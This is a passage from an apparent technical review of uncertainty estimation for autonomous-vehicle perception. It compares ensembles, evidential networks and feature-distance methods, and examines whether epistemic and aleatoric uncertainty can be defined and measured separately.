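A slow-down of 1.7 times is a large improvement on 50 times, but the comparison favours the faster method more than it appears to. The times cover only the decoder, running on a workstation graphics processor. The single network scores badly partly because it outputs no uncertainty about position. All the methods in the table share one encoder, including the ensemble, which would have about 216 million weights without sharing. If the encoder's features for a white trailer resemble those for sky, all five decoders receive the same misleading features.

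Other researchers pack several small networks into one or train a single network to reproduce an ensemble's variance, and *UfM* (2026) surveys these options. *Torch-Uncertainty* (2025), which presents a software library for such methods, reports that a packed ensemble takes about as much computation as a single network, while an ordinary ensemble takes roughly four times as much and dropout ten times. *UfM*'s own method, for depth estimation, runs the network once per image and checks whether the depth estimates from overlapping views agree as the camera moves.

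### Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs a distribution over possible class probabilities, so it needs only one pass and no second network. This is usually a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive number αₖ for each of the K classes. Each αₖ is 1 plus the evidence for that class, which works roughly like a count of supporting examples. If α₀ is the sum of the αₖ, the predicted probability of class k is αₖ/α₀. The epistemic estimate is the vacuity, u = K/α₀, which is the share of the distribution that no evidence supports.

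In *Invascal*, Turacan, Reichert and colleagues (2026) apply this to labelling lidar points. In their example with three classes, the network's preferences are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. With a total evidence of 1, the predicted probabilities are 0.48, 0.27 and 0.25, and the vacuity is 0.75. With a total evidence of 30, the probabilities are 0.85, 0.10 and 0.05, and the vacuity is 0.09. Vacuity does not measure ambiguity between classes. If the three values of α are 50, 50 and 1, the vacuity is 0.03 even though the first two classes are tied, so Turacan and colleagues also compute the entropy of the prediction.

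Annotators cannot label the right amount of evidence for a point. Turacan and colleagues therefore train a separate output so that 1 − u, where u is the vacuity, approaches the probability the network gave to the correct class, up to a cap. Points that the network often gets wrong end up with little evidence. But the network also gives the correct class a lower probability when a training point is ambiguous, so the vacuity can include some aleatoric uncertainty. An object unlike anything in the training set has no target, so the network must extrapolate well to give it a low evidence score.

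*SCREP* (2025) uses an evidential network to estimate the coordinates of points in a scene, and gives the usual formulas for numerical outputs. The network outputs four numbers, γ, λ, α and β. The prediction is γ, the aleatoric variance is β/(α − 1), and the epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by λ. If the aleatoric variance is 4 square metres, the epistemic variance is 0.5 square metres when λ is 8, and 8 square metres when λ is 0.5.

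Evidential outputs add little computing time. In *Trust It or Not* (2026), adding them to a network that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from images increased its running time by 4.9 milliseconds, or 9.3%.

### Distance from the training data

The later layers of a network turn each object in an image into a list of numbers, its features, and similar objects tend to have similar features. After training, feature-distance methods store the features of known examples, or one average list per class. They then measure the distance from a new object's features to the nearest stored ones and treat a large distance as high epistemic uncertainty. *The Road to Safety* describes CertainNet, a real-time detector for road scenes that uses the distance to the nearest class centre. A lidar version in *Role-based Effectiveness of an Epistemic Uncertainty Estimate in Training Models* (2026) measures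 how unusual the geometry around a point is compared with the training data.

The extra computation is a search through the stored features. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) stores 256 numbers per example and reports less than a millisecond per detection on a workstation graphics processor, with no additional passes through the network.

These methods assume, without comparing any networks, that networks which fit the training data would disagree about unfamiliar inputs. This is plausible but not always true. A bright pink truck may lie far from every stored example even though any reasonable network would recognise it. *The Road to Safety* notes more generally that the distance between features need not track the loss, which measures how wrong the prediction is.

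### On the vehicle's own computer

Workstation timings are a poor guide to how fast a network will run in a car. *Towards Latency-Aware 3D Streaming Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports 35.6 trillion operations per second for the RTX 3090, a high-end desktop graphics card, and 5.3 trillion for the Jetson AGX Orin, an embedded computer. If a network's speed depended only on arithmetic, it would take almost seven times as long to run on the Orin.

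Some recent driving models are so slow that they leave very little time for repeated passes. *Trailblazer-F* (2026) timed two of them on an Orin mounted in a vehicle. Its speed-up method cut one from 1.7 seconds per output to 0.87, and the other from 5.1 seconds to 3.7. Those times don't include an uncertainty estimate. Running the faster model five times in sequence would take more than four seconds. Object detectors are usually much smaller, but they share the computer with the car's other software.

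Specialised chips may help. *Algorithm and Hardware Co-Design for Efficient Complex-Valued Uncertainty Estimation* (2026) programmed a reconfigurable chip to run three dropout samples in 3.6 milliseconds for its larger model, compared with nearly 17 on a graphics processor. However, the networks were not driving networks, and three is a small number of samples.

*Uncertainty-Aware Autonomous Vehicles* (Manchingal, Amaritei et al., 2025) describes a real autonomous racing car whose software includes an uncertainty-aware classifier. The classifier assigns belief to sets of answers as well as to single ones, so it can support "a medium or a hard left turn" without choosing between them. When its uncertainty about the next turn is high, the controller lowers the requested speed. On 184 test images, the classifier was right 75.5% of the time, against 67.9% for an ordinary network. The entropy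 of its predictions was also clearly higher on images with fallen or randomly placed cones. The work usefully shows that a vehicle can act on an uncertainty estimate, but it covers only seven layouts of a cone-lined track, and entropy combines epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

Speed matters much less for validation, because a developer can process recordings after the drive. Even at the old rate of 7.5 seconds per image, a million frames would take one graphics processor 87 days, or ninety processors about a day. The car needs its own uncertainty estimate only if it must decide what to slow down for or which frames to upload. A developer could run a fast single-pass method in the car and an ensemble on the uploaded frames at the data centre.

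### Disagreement within a family of models

All these methods estimate uncertainty relative to a chosen model. Suppose an engineer wants to predict braking distance from speed and has a million measurements between 10 and 20 metres per second. For a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the true distance is v²/14, which is a curve, but the engineer considers only straight lines. With so much data, all the lines that fit about equally well are nearly identical. At 40 metres per second, they predict about 70 metres and differ from one another by a few centimetres. The car actually needs 114 metres, so these lines are all about 44 metres short even though the epistemic uncertainty is almost zero. If the engineer had considered flexible curves instead, many would have fitted the same measurements but given widely different predictions at 40 metres per second.

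Neural networks are far more flexible than straight lines, but the members of an ensemble usually share an architecture, a dataset and its labels. If the sides of trailers were labelled wrongly, every member would learn the same error, and comparing their predictions would not reveal it.

*The Road to Safety* describes another definition of epistemic uncertainty, used by some researchers, that does refer to the truth. This is excess risk, the expected loss of a network minus the expected loss of the best possible predictor. Suppose every network in an ensemble assigns a probability of 1% to "pedestrian" for a person in plain view. The mutual information is zero, but the excess risk, measured with the usual logarithmic loss, is log₂ 100, about 6.6 bits, because the best predictor would have assigned 100%. Excess risk is much closer to what a safety engineer wants to know, but computing it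 for a real road scene requires the best possible predictor, which nobody has.

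## Why only the reducible kind is proposed, and what reducible means

Nobody has the best possible predictor, so developers need some other number to guide their work. Researchers most often propose an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, usually on the grounds that this kind of uncertainty is reducible. Kendall and Gal define it as uncertainty that enough data can explain away, and *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) calls this the most-cited definition in the field. In *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the idea by comparing asking whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails with asking whether the Swahili word *kichwa* means "head" or "tail". Someone who speaks no Swahili might give each answer a 50% probability in both cases, but a dictionary can settle only the question about the word.

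### The argument in six steps

The case for relying on epistemic uncertainty runs roughly as follows:

1. A signal used in development should point to something the developer can change.
2. More data lower epistemic uncertainty but not aleatoric uncertainty.
3. Developers can estimate the two separately.
4. Networks fail where their epistemic uncertainty is high.
5. Epistemic uncertainty should therefore decide which situations the developer collects and trains on next.
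6. Once it is low across the whole operational design domain, that counts as evidence that the system is safe.

McAllister and colleagues support much of this. They say that enough data mitigates epistemic uncertainty, and they treat it as a measure of "familiarity", or how close a new situation is to those the network has already encountered. They also call recognising unfamiliar situations a crucial requirement for safety. But they want each stage of the driving pipeline to pass on both kinds of uncertainty, so they do not suggest ignoring the aleatoric kind. They leave open whether a developer gains more by improving the uncertainty estimate or by improving the network.

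Kendall and Gal conclude that safety-critical applications need epistemic uncertainty to recognise examples unlike the training data. They also find that aleatoric uncertainty is more useful to model when data are plentiful, because the data have already removed most of the epistemic uncertainty. On the CamVid road scenes, modelling epistemic uncertainty raised the overlap score by only 0.1 percentage points, a third of the gain from modelling aleatoric uncertainty.

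Neither paper goes as far as step 6, which requires much more of the estimate than step 5 does. The score only has to be high for some of the situations the network hasn't learned to be useful for retraining, but it has to be high for nearly all of them to count as evidence of safety, because any it misses will look like situations the network has learned.

Experiments are needed to show whether the estimates separate the two kinds of uncertainty, predict failures and pick useful data. The first two steps depend on what a developer can change and on what "reduce" means, so they come before those experiments.

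### What a developer can change

Step 1 is reasonable for choosing training data. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that the source of an uncertainty may be irrelevant to a system that must answer at once. It matters when the system can decline to answer, or when somebody can act to reduce the uncertainty. A developer with a million recorded frames and the money to label 10,000 can reduce it by choosing which frames to label. Spending the whole budget on frames too foggy for anyone to interpret would teach the network very little.

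But developers can change more than the training set. McAllister and colleagues note that automated vehicles can use more of the electromagnetic spectrum than human drivers, and so perceive better through rain, fog, dust, smoke and darkness. If a camera-only car records high aleatoric uncertainty all winter, that is a fairly direct reason to fit a radar. Developers could also lower the car's speed in fog, or exclude fog from its operational design domain.

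Step 1 therefore favours epistemic uncertainty only when more data is the only available remedy. That is nearly the case for a software team supporting 200,000 cars that customers already own, but not for the engineers choosing sensors for the next model.

Someone deciding whether to release a car needs to know how often it will hit people, and a collision in fog counts as much as one with an unfamiliar vehicle. The size of the risk doesn't depend on whether more data would have prevented the collision, though that does affect what the company should do next.

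### Kendall and Gal's dataset-size experiment

Kendall and Gal's best evidence for step 2 is that epistemic variance on Make3D fell as they enlarged the training set. Their full results also cover CamVid and NYUv2, a dataset of room photographs. The depth and road-scene halves of the table use different measures, so their uncertainty figures can't be compared with each other.

| Training set | Test scenes | Accuracy | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
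|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter of Make3D | Make3D | 5.76 m error | 0.506 | 7.73 |
| Half of Make3D | Make3D | 4.62 m error | 0.521 | 4.38 |
| All of Make3D | Make3D | 3.87 m error | 0.485 | 2.78 |
| Quarter of Make3D | Rooms | not given | 0.388 | 15.0 |
| All of Make3D | Rooms | not given | 0.461 | 4.87 |
| Quarter of CamVid | CamVid | 57.2% overlap | 0.106 | 1.96 |
| Half of CamVid | CamVid | 62.9% overlap | 0.156 | 1.66 |
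| All of CamVid | CamVid | 67.5% overlap | 0.111 | 1.36 |
| Quarter of CamVid | Rooms | not given | 0.247 | 10.9 |
| All of CamVid | Rooms | not given | 0.264 | 11.8 |

On familiar scenes, the results mostly agree with step 2. Each doubling of the Make3D training set cut the epistemic variance by about 40%. On CamVid, two doublings cut it by only 15% and 18%, and at that rate halving it would take about fourteen times as much data. The aleatoric estimate barely changed on Make3D. On CamVid it rose by nearly half and then fell back, which may be chance, since Kendall and Gal report one figure per training set and no error bars.

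The results for rooms are harder to interpret. The network trained on all of Make3D had an average epistemic variance of 4.87 on rooms. As expected, this is higher than its 2.78 on familiar scenes, but it is lower than the 7.73 that an earlier network, trained on a quarter of the data, had on familiar scenes. Going by these averages, an alarm set at 6 would have gone off for familiar scenes with the earlier network but not for rooms with the later one. An epistemic score therefore has no fixed meaning across software versions.

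Training on more of Make3D also cut the variance on rooms by two thirds, although none of the added images showed a room. Perhaps those images taught the network something about perspective that also holds indoors. Or the sampled networks' predictions for rooms may have converged without becoming more accurate, which would be dangerous in a car. Kendall and Gal give no accuracy for rooms, so their figures fit either explanation. They conclude that more data removes epistemic uncertainty except on scenes unlike the training set. The depth results don't fit this conclusion, but the CamVid results do, since the uncertainty score for rooms rose slightly with more training data.

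They also say that aleatoric uncertainty does not increase on such scenes, but in their own CamVid results it more than doubled, from 0.111 on roads to 0.264 on rooms.

Both datasets are very small by current standards. Make3D has 400 training images and CamVid has 367, so a quarter of either is about 100 images. CamVid has about 63 million labelled pixels, and Kendall and Gal describe it as a large-data setting, but neighbouring pixels are nearly identical, and 367 street scenes are unlikely to include an overturned truck. The results show that epistemic estimates from one dropout method fell when a small training set grew fourfold. A developer who already has a million frames cannot tell from these results how much another million would lower the estimates, or whether they would fall at all for rare vehicles.

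Bickford Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, call the table's implications about growing datasets misleading. They argue that a model's aleatoric estimate from a finite dataset is an estimate of the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and that it can be badly wrong.

### A boundary that depends on the model

Structural engineers faced the same problem before deep learning researchers did. *Aleatory or epistemic?* (Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, 2009), a paper on structural reliability, calls an uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a possibility of reducing it by gathering more data or refining the model, and aleatory otherwise. By this definition, two competent engineers with different models can classify the same uncertainty differently and both be right. *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning*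 (Fakour, Mosleh and Ramezani, 2024) accordingly describes the categories as "fluid".

According to Hüllermeier and Waegeman, whether uncertainty is classed as aleatoric or epistemic depends on four parts of the learning problem: the inputs, the possible outputs, the family of models and the distribution that the data come from. "More data" means more examples with all four held fixed. If an engineer changes one of them, aleatoric uncertainty can turn into epistemic uncertainty, or the reverse.

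Take the inputs first. Let x be the camera image, y the distance to a trailer and z a measurement from a new sensor. A standard identity splits the original aleatoric variance in two:

Var(y | x) = E[Var(y | x, z) | x] + Var(E[y | x, z] | x).

The first term on the right is the average variance that remains after the sensor is added. The second is the part the sensor removes. Since a variance is never negative, the new sensor cannot raise aleatoric variance on average. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, also notes that measuring more features can lower aleatoric uncertainty. Hüllermeier and Waegeman add that epistemic uncertainty tends to rise as a result, because a model with more inputs is harder to fit and needs more data.

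What counts as noise also depends on the family of models. In the earlier example, an engineer fitted straight lines to braking distances that followed the curve v²/14. Suppose the measurements between 10 and 20 metres per second contain no noise. The best straight line still has a root-mean-square error of about 0.53 metres, which a model restricted to straight lines would learn as noise. A model that allows curves would fit the measurements perfectly and estimate the noise as zero.

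Researchers disagree about what to call those 0.53 metres. *Position* (2025), a paper mainly about language-model agents, describes two schools. One calls error aleatoric if it would remain even with infinite data within the chosen model family. The other uses the word only for uncertainty that no possible model could remove, because the inputs lack the necessary information, and calls the rest epistemic. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* lists several more definitions, including one that defines epistemic uncertainty as distance from the training data, without mentioning reducibility.

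The distribution can change because the world changes. Hüllermeier and Waegeman mention problems in which some classes disappear while new ones appear. Rental e-scooters were a new class on the road, and collecting more street recordings before they arrived could not have reduced a network's uncertainty about them.

Finally, engineers have to estimate the noise level itself from data. Li, in *Aleatory and ePistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, gives the example of wind on a building. The wind is random, but engineers estimate its statistics from past records, so more records improve their model of the randomness. Additional foggy images can likewise improve a network's estimate of how widely its predicted distances scatter in fog, without reducing the scatter.

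### Fog, a parked van and an unsignalled turn

Suppose a camera estimates the distance to a trailer in fog with a standard deviation of 5 metres, so the aleatoric variance is 25 square metres. The manufacturer then adds a radar whose range errors are independent of the camera's and have a standard deviation of 1 metre. Combining the two estimates gives a variance of 1/(1/25 + 1/1), or about 0.96 square metres. Adding the radar has removed over 95% of the "irreducible" variance, even though the fog and the trailer are the same.

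The new network's epistemic uncertainty is high at first because it has not yet been trained on radar readings, and old recordings made without radar are of limited help. But the developer can lower this uncertainty by collecting more data, which would not have lowered the uncertainty it replaced.

A child hidden behind a parked van can involve either kind of uncertainty, depending on what the network has to predict. If no part of the child is visible, the image can't show whether a child is there, and that uncertainty is aleatoric. Uncertainty about how often children step out from behind vans on similar streets is epistemic, because more data reduce it. If the developer has recorded 500 passes by such vans and one child stepping out, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 90. After 500,000 passes and 1,000 children, the range narrows to between roughly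 1 in 530 and 1 in 470. The epistemic uncertainty about the rate has almost disappeared, but the image still can't show whether a child is behind a particular van.

The remaining uncertainty is also easy to overlook. At a rate of 1 in 500, the entropy of the answer is only 0.02 bits, compared with 1 bit when both answers are equally likely. This is about as certain as predictions on the road ever get, but the car should still slow down. McAllister and colleagues mention another remedy, which is to move to get a better view. The car might get a view past the van by steering slightly away from the kerb. If the child's feet are visible under the van but the network has not learned to detect them, part of the uncertainty is epistemic, and further training can also help.

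The unsignalled turn is a variation on McAllister and colleagues' example of an oncoming car whose flashing indicator went undetected. Better training could fix that error because the indicator was visible in the image, but when a driver doesn't signal, there is no flashing indicator to detect. Suppose 30% of oncoming cars at a certain junction turn without signalling. For a network that sees only each car's position and speed, the entropy of whether a car will turn is 0.88 bits. A sharper camera might show that a quarter of the cars have their front wheels turned. If 90% of those cars turn and 10% of the others do, the average entropy drops to 0.47 bits.

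Sharper cameras can reduce aleatoric uncertainty only so far, because some drivers have not yet decided what to do. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) argues that the word "aleatoric" covers both uncertainty that is irreducible in practice for a chosen model and uncertainty built into the underlying theory, as in fundamental physics. Most uncertainty on the road looks like the first kind. Even an undecided driver will have decided a second or two later. But McAllister and colleagues estimate that a lidar range of 100 metres and a speed of 30 metres per second allow about 3.3 seconds of useful prediction, so the car may not be able to wait for that decision.

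### What each remedy lowers

The cases suggest the following effects. They are tendencies, and a particular estimate can behave differently.

| Remedy | Epistemic uncertainty | Aleatoric uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| More data from the same source | Falls for situations that the source covers | Stays the same, though the network estimates it better |
| Data from a new source | Falls for situations that the old source missed | Stays the same for a given input |
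| A new sensor | Rises until the network has enough data from it | Falls if the sensor adds relevant information |
| More consistent labels | Falls faster, because each example is more informative | Falls by the part due to annotators' disagreement |
| A larger model | Can rise until the training set grows | Falls if the smaller model mistook structure for noise |

Hüllermeier and Waegeman use rectangles to illustrate the effect of a larger model. The learner must draw a rectangle that contains all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. If its sides must be horizontal and vertical, every rectangle that fits the data may classify a new point the same way. If the learner may also tilt the rectangle, some rectangles that fit the same data classify the point differently, so epistemic uncertainty goes up. The restricted model looked better informed only because it made a stronger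 assumption about the rectangle's orientation.

Better labels can also raise the score. If the training labels all mark the sides of trailers as background, the networks in an ensemble agree about them. After annotators correct the labels in the first few dozen images, the networks may begin to disagree. A developer who looked only at the score would think the correction had made things worse.

### Defining reducibility by the decision and the data

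Bickford Smith and colleagues propose replacing the two categories with a definition that states what "reducible" depends on. They begin with an action a, an unknown answer z and a loss ℓ(a, z), which is the cost of taking that action when that answer is true. The uncertainty of a model's beliefs p is the loss that the model expects from its own best action:

h[p] = minₐ E[ℓ(a, z)], with z drawn from p.

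If the action is to state a number and the loss is the squared error, h is the variance. If the action is to state probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer, h is the entropy. Variance and entropy are therefore special cases of h, each suited to a particular task.

Let p₀ be the model's beliefs now, and p∞ its beliefs after unlimited further data collected under a policy π, which is a rule for choosing what to record or label. Then

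reducible uncertainty = h[p₀] − E[h[p∞]],

where E averages over the data that the policy might produce. The second term is the irreducible part. Three choices fix the split: the loss, the learning method that turns data into beliefs, and the policy.

To see how much the loss matters, suppose an object on the road is either a rock or a plastic bag. Braking for a bag has a loss of 1, hitting a rock has a loss of 1,000, and the other two outcomes have no loss. Braking is the best action in all three rows below.

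| Probability of a rock | Entropy | Expected loss from braking |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 0.99 |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | 0.01 |

Entropy ranks the object that is equally likely to be a rock or a bag as by far the most uncertain. The braking loss ranks the object with a 1% chance of being a rock first, because the car will almost certainly brake unnecessarily. If more data could teach the network to tell rocks from bags perfectly, it would reduce the expected loss per encounter by 0.99 for this object, but by only 0.50 for the evenly balanced one. A developer who used entropy to decide which data to collect would therefore start with the wrong object, at least for this loss.

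The learning method matters because the wrong one can waste good data. In the braking example, fitting straight lines leaves about 0.28 square metres of variance however many measurements the developer takes. Fitting curves would remove that variance, given enough measurements. A less artificial case is a company that retrains only the last layers of its network. If the earlier layers give a white trailer and a bright sky nearly the same features, new trailer images may help little, even though they would help if the company retrained the whole network.

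The canopied mobility scooter from the earlier example has a mutual information of 0.92 bits whatever the policy, but the policy affects how much of it new recordings will remove. Labelled scooters will remove most of it if the company records in town centres, but recording only on motorways, where no such scooters appear, may remove none.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* gives a formal example of the same problem. The answer depends on a hidden fact with two equally likely values. Data from the usual source carry no information about this fact, so the mutual information stays at log 2, or one bit, however much the learner collects, but a single observation from elsewhere reveals the fact exactly. The paper therefore divides epistemic uncertainty into a "sample-reducible" part, which more samples of the same kind remove, and a "mechanism-reducible" part, which goes away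 only if the learner changes where the data come from. For a car company, this change could mean sending test vehicles to another country or staging a scene on a track.

Bickford Smith and colleagues give one set of conditions under which the policy stops mattering in the long run: the model family contains the truth, updating follows Bayes' rule exactly, and the policy samples densely from all possible inputs. We cannot be confident that any of these holds for a driving network.

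Under their definition, new data can also raise uncertainty. A network that gives a white trailer a 99% probability of being sky has an entropy of 0.08 bits. If training on a few labelled trailers lowers that probability to 70%, the entropy rises to 0.88 bits, even though the network has improved.

### Why engineers can still use the distinction

The distinction is still useful. Accountants separate fixed costs from variable ones, even though almost every cost is variable over ten years, because a manager planning the next quarter needs to know which costs can change. Similarly, once an engineering team has settled the sensors, network, loss and collection method for the next release, there is a definite answer to which uncertainty more data would reduce. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen define the categories as relative but still find them useful "from a pragmatic standpoint", because they show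 which uncertainties could be reduced.

Bickford Smith and colleagues are more critical of the categories, but they too accept that measures of this kind can guide data collection. Since data is always limited, they recommend estimating how much a limited batch would lower the uncertainty. They also explain why the BALD score can help in choosing examples even where it poorly estimates the long-run reduction. In their simulations, it tracked the eventual fall in predictive uncertainty less closely than it tracked what the model would learn about its parameters from the next observation, and a developer choosing the next examples to label mostly needs the short-run figure.

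Keeping epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty apart can take a lot of effort. In earthquake engineering, the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee's method requires analysts to treat them separately. According to *Treatment of Uncertainty* (National Academies Press), much or even most of the effort in such an analysis would go into handling uncertainty.

Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen give another reason to distinguish the two kinds of uncertainty, one that doesn't depend on whether data can help. Epistemic uncertainty can make separate events depend on one another. Suppose 1,000 cars run the same software, and each meets one trailer standing across the road. If sensor noise gives each car an independent 1% chance of failing to detect its trailer, about ten cars will fail, and almost never more than twenty. If instead there is a 1% chance that the network never learned to recognise such trailers,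 the expected number of failures is still ten, but there is a 99% chance that no car fails and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do. A developer who reports only the expected number treats these two fleets as equally safe.

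## Whether the two kinds can be measured separately

To tell a fleet with noisy sensors from one with a shared gap in its training, a developer needs to know how much of the uncertainty is aleatoric and how much is epistemic. Step 3 of the argument for relying on epistemic uncertainty assumes that the formulas measure the two separately. The formulas always return two numbers, but both may rise together whichever kind of uncertainty has increased. Researchers call two estimates disentangled if each responds only to its own kind of uncertainty.

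### An early sign

Kendall and Gal trained one version of their network to estimate only aleatoric uncertainty and another to estimate only epistemic uncertainty. They then discarded the most uncertain pixels in stages and measured accuracy on the rest. Accuracy rose steadily for both versions, and the two accuracy curves were almost the same. Kendall and Gal inferred that the two estimates rank pixels similarly, and that either estimate partly compensates when the other is missing.

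Similar curves don't prove that the rankings match, because two rankings could discard different errors at the same rate. In one road scene, the model failed to label the footpath, where the epistemic estimate was high but the aleatoric estimate was not.

The two estimates can also rise together because both kinds of uncertainty are high. Distant objects in the Make3D images are hard to measure, which raises aleatoric uncertainty, and the dataset has no labels beyond 70 metres, which raises epistemic uncertainty. Accurate estimates of both should therefore be high for a building 100 metres away.

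### How the estimates mix

A network's learned variance can include epistemic uncertainty as well as noise, because it grows with errors from any source. It can also leave out real noise. A large network that memorises 200 foggy images makes almost no errors on them, so its learned variance falls almost to zero even though the fog is just as thick.

Even a perfect Bayesian learner would mix the two when data are scarce. Suppose annotators must label canopied mobility scooters as either "pedestrian" or "vehicle", and in fact they always choose "pedestrian". The true aleatoric uncertainty is zero. The learner doesn't know this, and begins by treating every possible share of "pedestrian" labels, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. Exact updating gives the following estimates, in bits:

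| Scooters labelled so far | Total | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 |

Enough labels would remove all of the uncertainty in this table, yet the formula counts most of it as aleatoric. The first ten labels lower the aleatoric estimate by 0.36 bits and the epistemic estimate by only 0.23 bits.

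In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues also attribute entanglement to inaccurate estimates from finite data. In their simulations, the errors were large when there were few data, even with exact updating, and shrank as data accumulated. They also cite earlier experiments in which treating all of the predictive entropy as reducible would have been more accurate than using the mutual information. Such errors could still matter to a developer with a million frames, because perhaps only ten of those frames show a canopied scooter.

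### A ceiling on mutual information

The aleatoric and epistemic estimates also come from the same networks and have to add up to the total uncertainty. Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, question whether they should add up, and identify several incoherencies in using mutual information to measure epistemic uncertainty. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, summarise one of the earlier paper's objections: with two classes, the total cannot exceed 1 bit, so if the aleatoric estimate is 1 bit, the epistemic estimate has to be zero, however little the network has learned.

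The ceiling can lower the epistemic estimate long before the aleatoric estimate reaches its maximum. In the earlier example of an unfamiliar scooter in clear weather, half the networks gave "pedestrian" a probability of 99% and half gave it 1%, so the epistemic estimate was 0.92 bits. Suppose fog makes all of them less confident, so that half give it 70% and half give it 30%. The epistemic estimate falls to 0.12 bits and the aleatoric estimate rises to 0.88 bits, although no network has learned anything about scooters.

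The epistemic estimate is also oddly low for a learner with no information about how annotators label scooters. It is 0.28 bits in the first row of the table above, less than a third of the estimate for networks that make highly confident but conflicting predictions.

The measure has a partial defence. According to *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024), entropy and mutual information remain meaningful for a single predictive distribution, and Wimmer and colleagues challenge their use on a distribution over such distributions. The ceiling also does little harm in choosing images for annotators, because a label on a foggy image reveals little, so a low score makes sense. But the low score is misleading for finding out whether the network has learned to recognise scooters.

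### A curve with known noise

Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested several methods on data with known noise. They generated 1,000 points from the curve x sin x, for x between 0 and 10, and added noise whose spread grew with x. They then tested the networks on x between 10 and 15.

A single network correctly predicted that the noise would keep growing beyond 10, but an ensemble of five networks gave a constant aleatoric estimate there, as did Flipout, a method that randomly perturbs a network's weights. With the standard learned-variance loss, the ensemble's epistemic estimate also stayed low outside the training range. It rose when Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori used a modified loss that gives more weight to points with a large predicted variance. Other researchers had designed this loss to improve the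 noise estimate, but it also changed the epistemic estimate.

Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori also trained networks to recognise eight emotions in photographs of faces. Ten annotators had labelled each photograph, so the spread of labels gave a rough measure of the true ambiguity. On the five most ambiguous test images, the aleatoric estimates mostly resembled the annotators' answers. The epistemic estimates varied much more between methods, and Flipout's was about zero even when its answer was wrong. The comparison covered only five faces and was done by eye, but Flipout's results agreed with its behaviour on the curve. They advise against Flipout where the distinction between the two kinds matters, and found that ensembles performed best overall.

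### Nineteen methods on ImageNet

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) reports a much larger comparison, in which 19 reimplemented methods were evaluated on 13 tasks. It used two collections of labelled images, the large ImageNet and the smaller CIFAR-10. Twelve of the methods produce a distribution over predictions, which the entropy formula can split into two estimates.

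On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the epistemic and aleatoric estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve methods. A value of 1 would mean that both estimates ranked the images in the same order. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was at least 0.88 for eleven of the twelve methods. A second decomposition formula gave similar results.

Some of this correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet's training set. Mucsányi and colleagues tried to measure the unavoidable part by comparing annotators' disagreement with the models' epistemic estimates. They put it at 0.45 or less and concluded that the formulas cause the rest.

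No method was best at everything:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Detecting corrupted images | Mahalanobis distance did best at the severity used to train it, but lost its advantage at the next severity |
| Matching annotators' disagreement | Almost all methods had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 |
| Predicting whether an answer is right | Evidential networks did best, but lost their advantage when compared at similar accuracy |
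| Giving calibrated probabilities | The Laplace approximation and temperature scaling improved results greatly |

Mahalanobis distance is a feature-distance method that accounts for the normal spread of the features. Temperature scaling divides all of a network's scores by one number, chosen using held-out data.

The Mahalanobis score was almost uncorrelated with annotators' disagreement, as an epistemic estimate should be. Mucsányi and colleagues therefore paired it with the entropy of an ordinary network as the aleatoric estimate. The two had a rank correlation of only 0.15. This is the most promising separation in their benchmark, but the Mahalanobis score worked best on the kind of corruption they had trained it on. Another method based on distances between features was the worst at detecting corrupted images. It ranked a corrupted image above a clean one 67.5% of the time, where guessing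 would give 50%.

### Changing one kind at a time

De Jong and colleagues propose testing disentanglement by varying one kind of uncertainty while holding the other fixed, and observing which estimates change. They reject correlation as a test because, if noisy images are also less familiar, good estimates of the two kinds have to be correlated.

In their first experiment, De Jong and colleagues retrain a network on between 1% and 100% of its training set. As the dataset shrinks, accuracy falls, and the epistemic estimate should rise while the aleatoric estimate stays constant. In the second, they randomly swap the labels of between 0% and 100% of the training images. As more labels are swapped, the aleatoric estimate should rise while the epistemic estimate stays constant. They compute how closely each estimate follows the loss of accuracy in each experiment, and average the four departures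 from the ideal into an error score. A perfect pair of estimates scores 0. Reporting the total uncertainty as both estimates would score 0.5, because the total rises in both experiments, while each estimate should rise in only one.

Many tests check only whether a network's epistemic score is higher on unfamiliar images. Total uncertainty would also pass such a test, so passing it does not show that the score separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty.

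Kendall and Gal's approach to classification, which adds learned noise to the class scores, did badly. Combined with Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10, it had an error of 0.661, worse than reporting the total uncertainty for both kinds. Dropout with the entropy formula had an error of 0.295 on the same data. Flipout with the entropy formula had the lowest average error over four datasets, 0.363. This is surprising because Flipout had failed on the curve and the faces, although those earlier experiments had disabled its prior and the later ones used one.

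The results for ensembles with the entropy formula depended heavily on how the networks were trained. This table lists correlations without their signs, and 0 is ideal.

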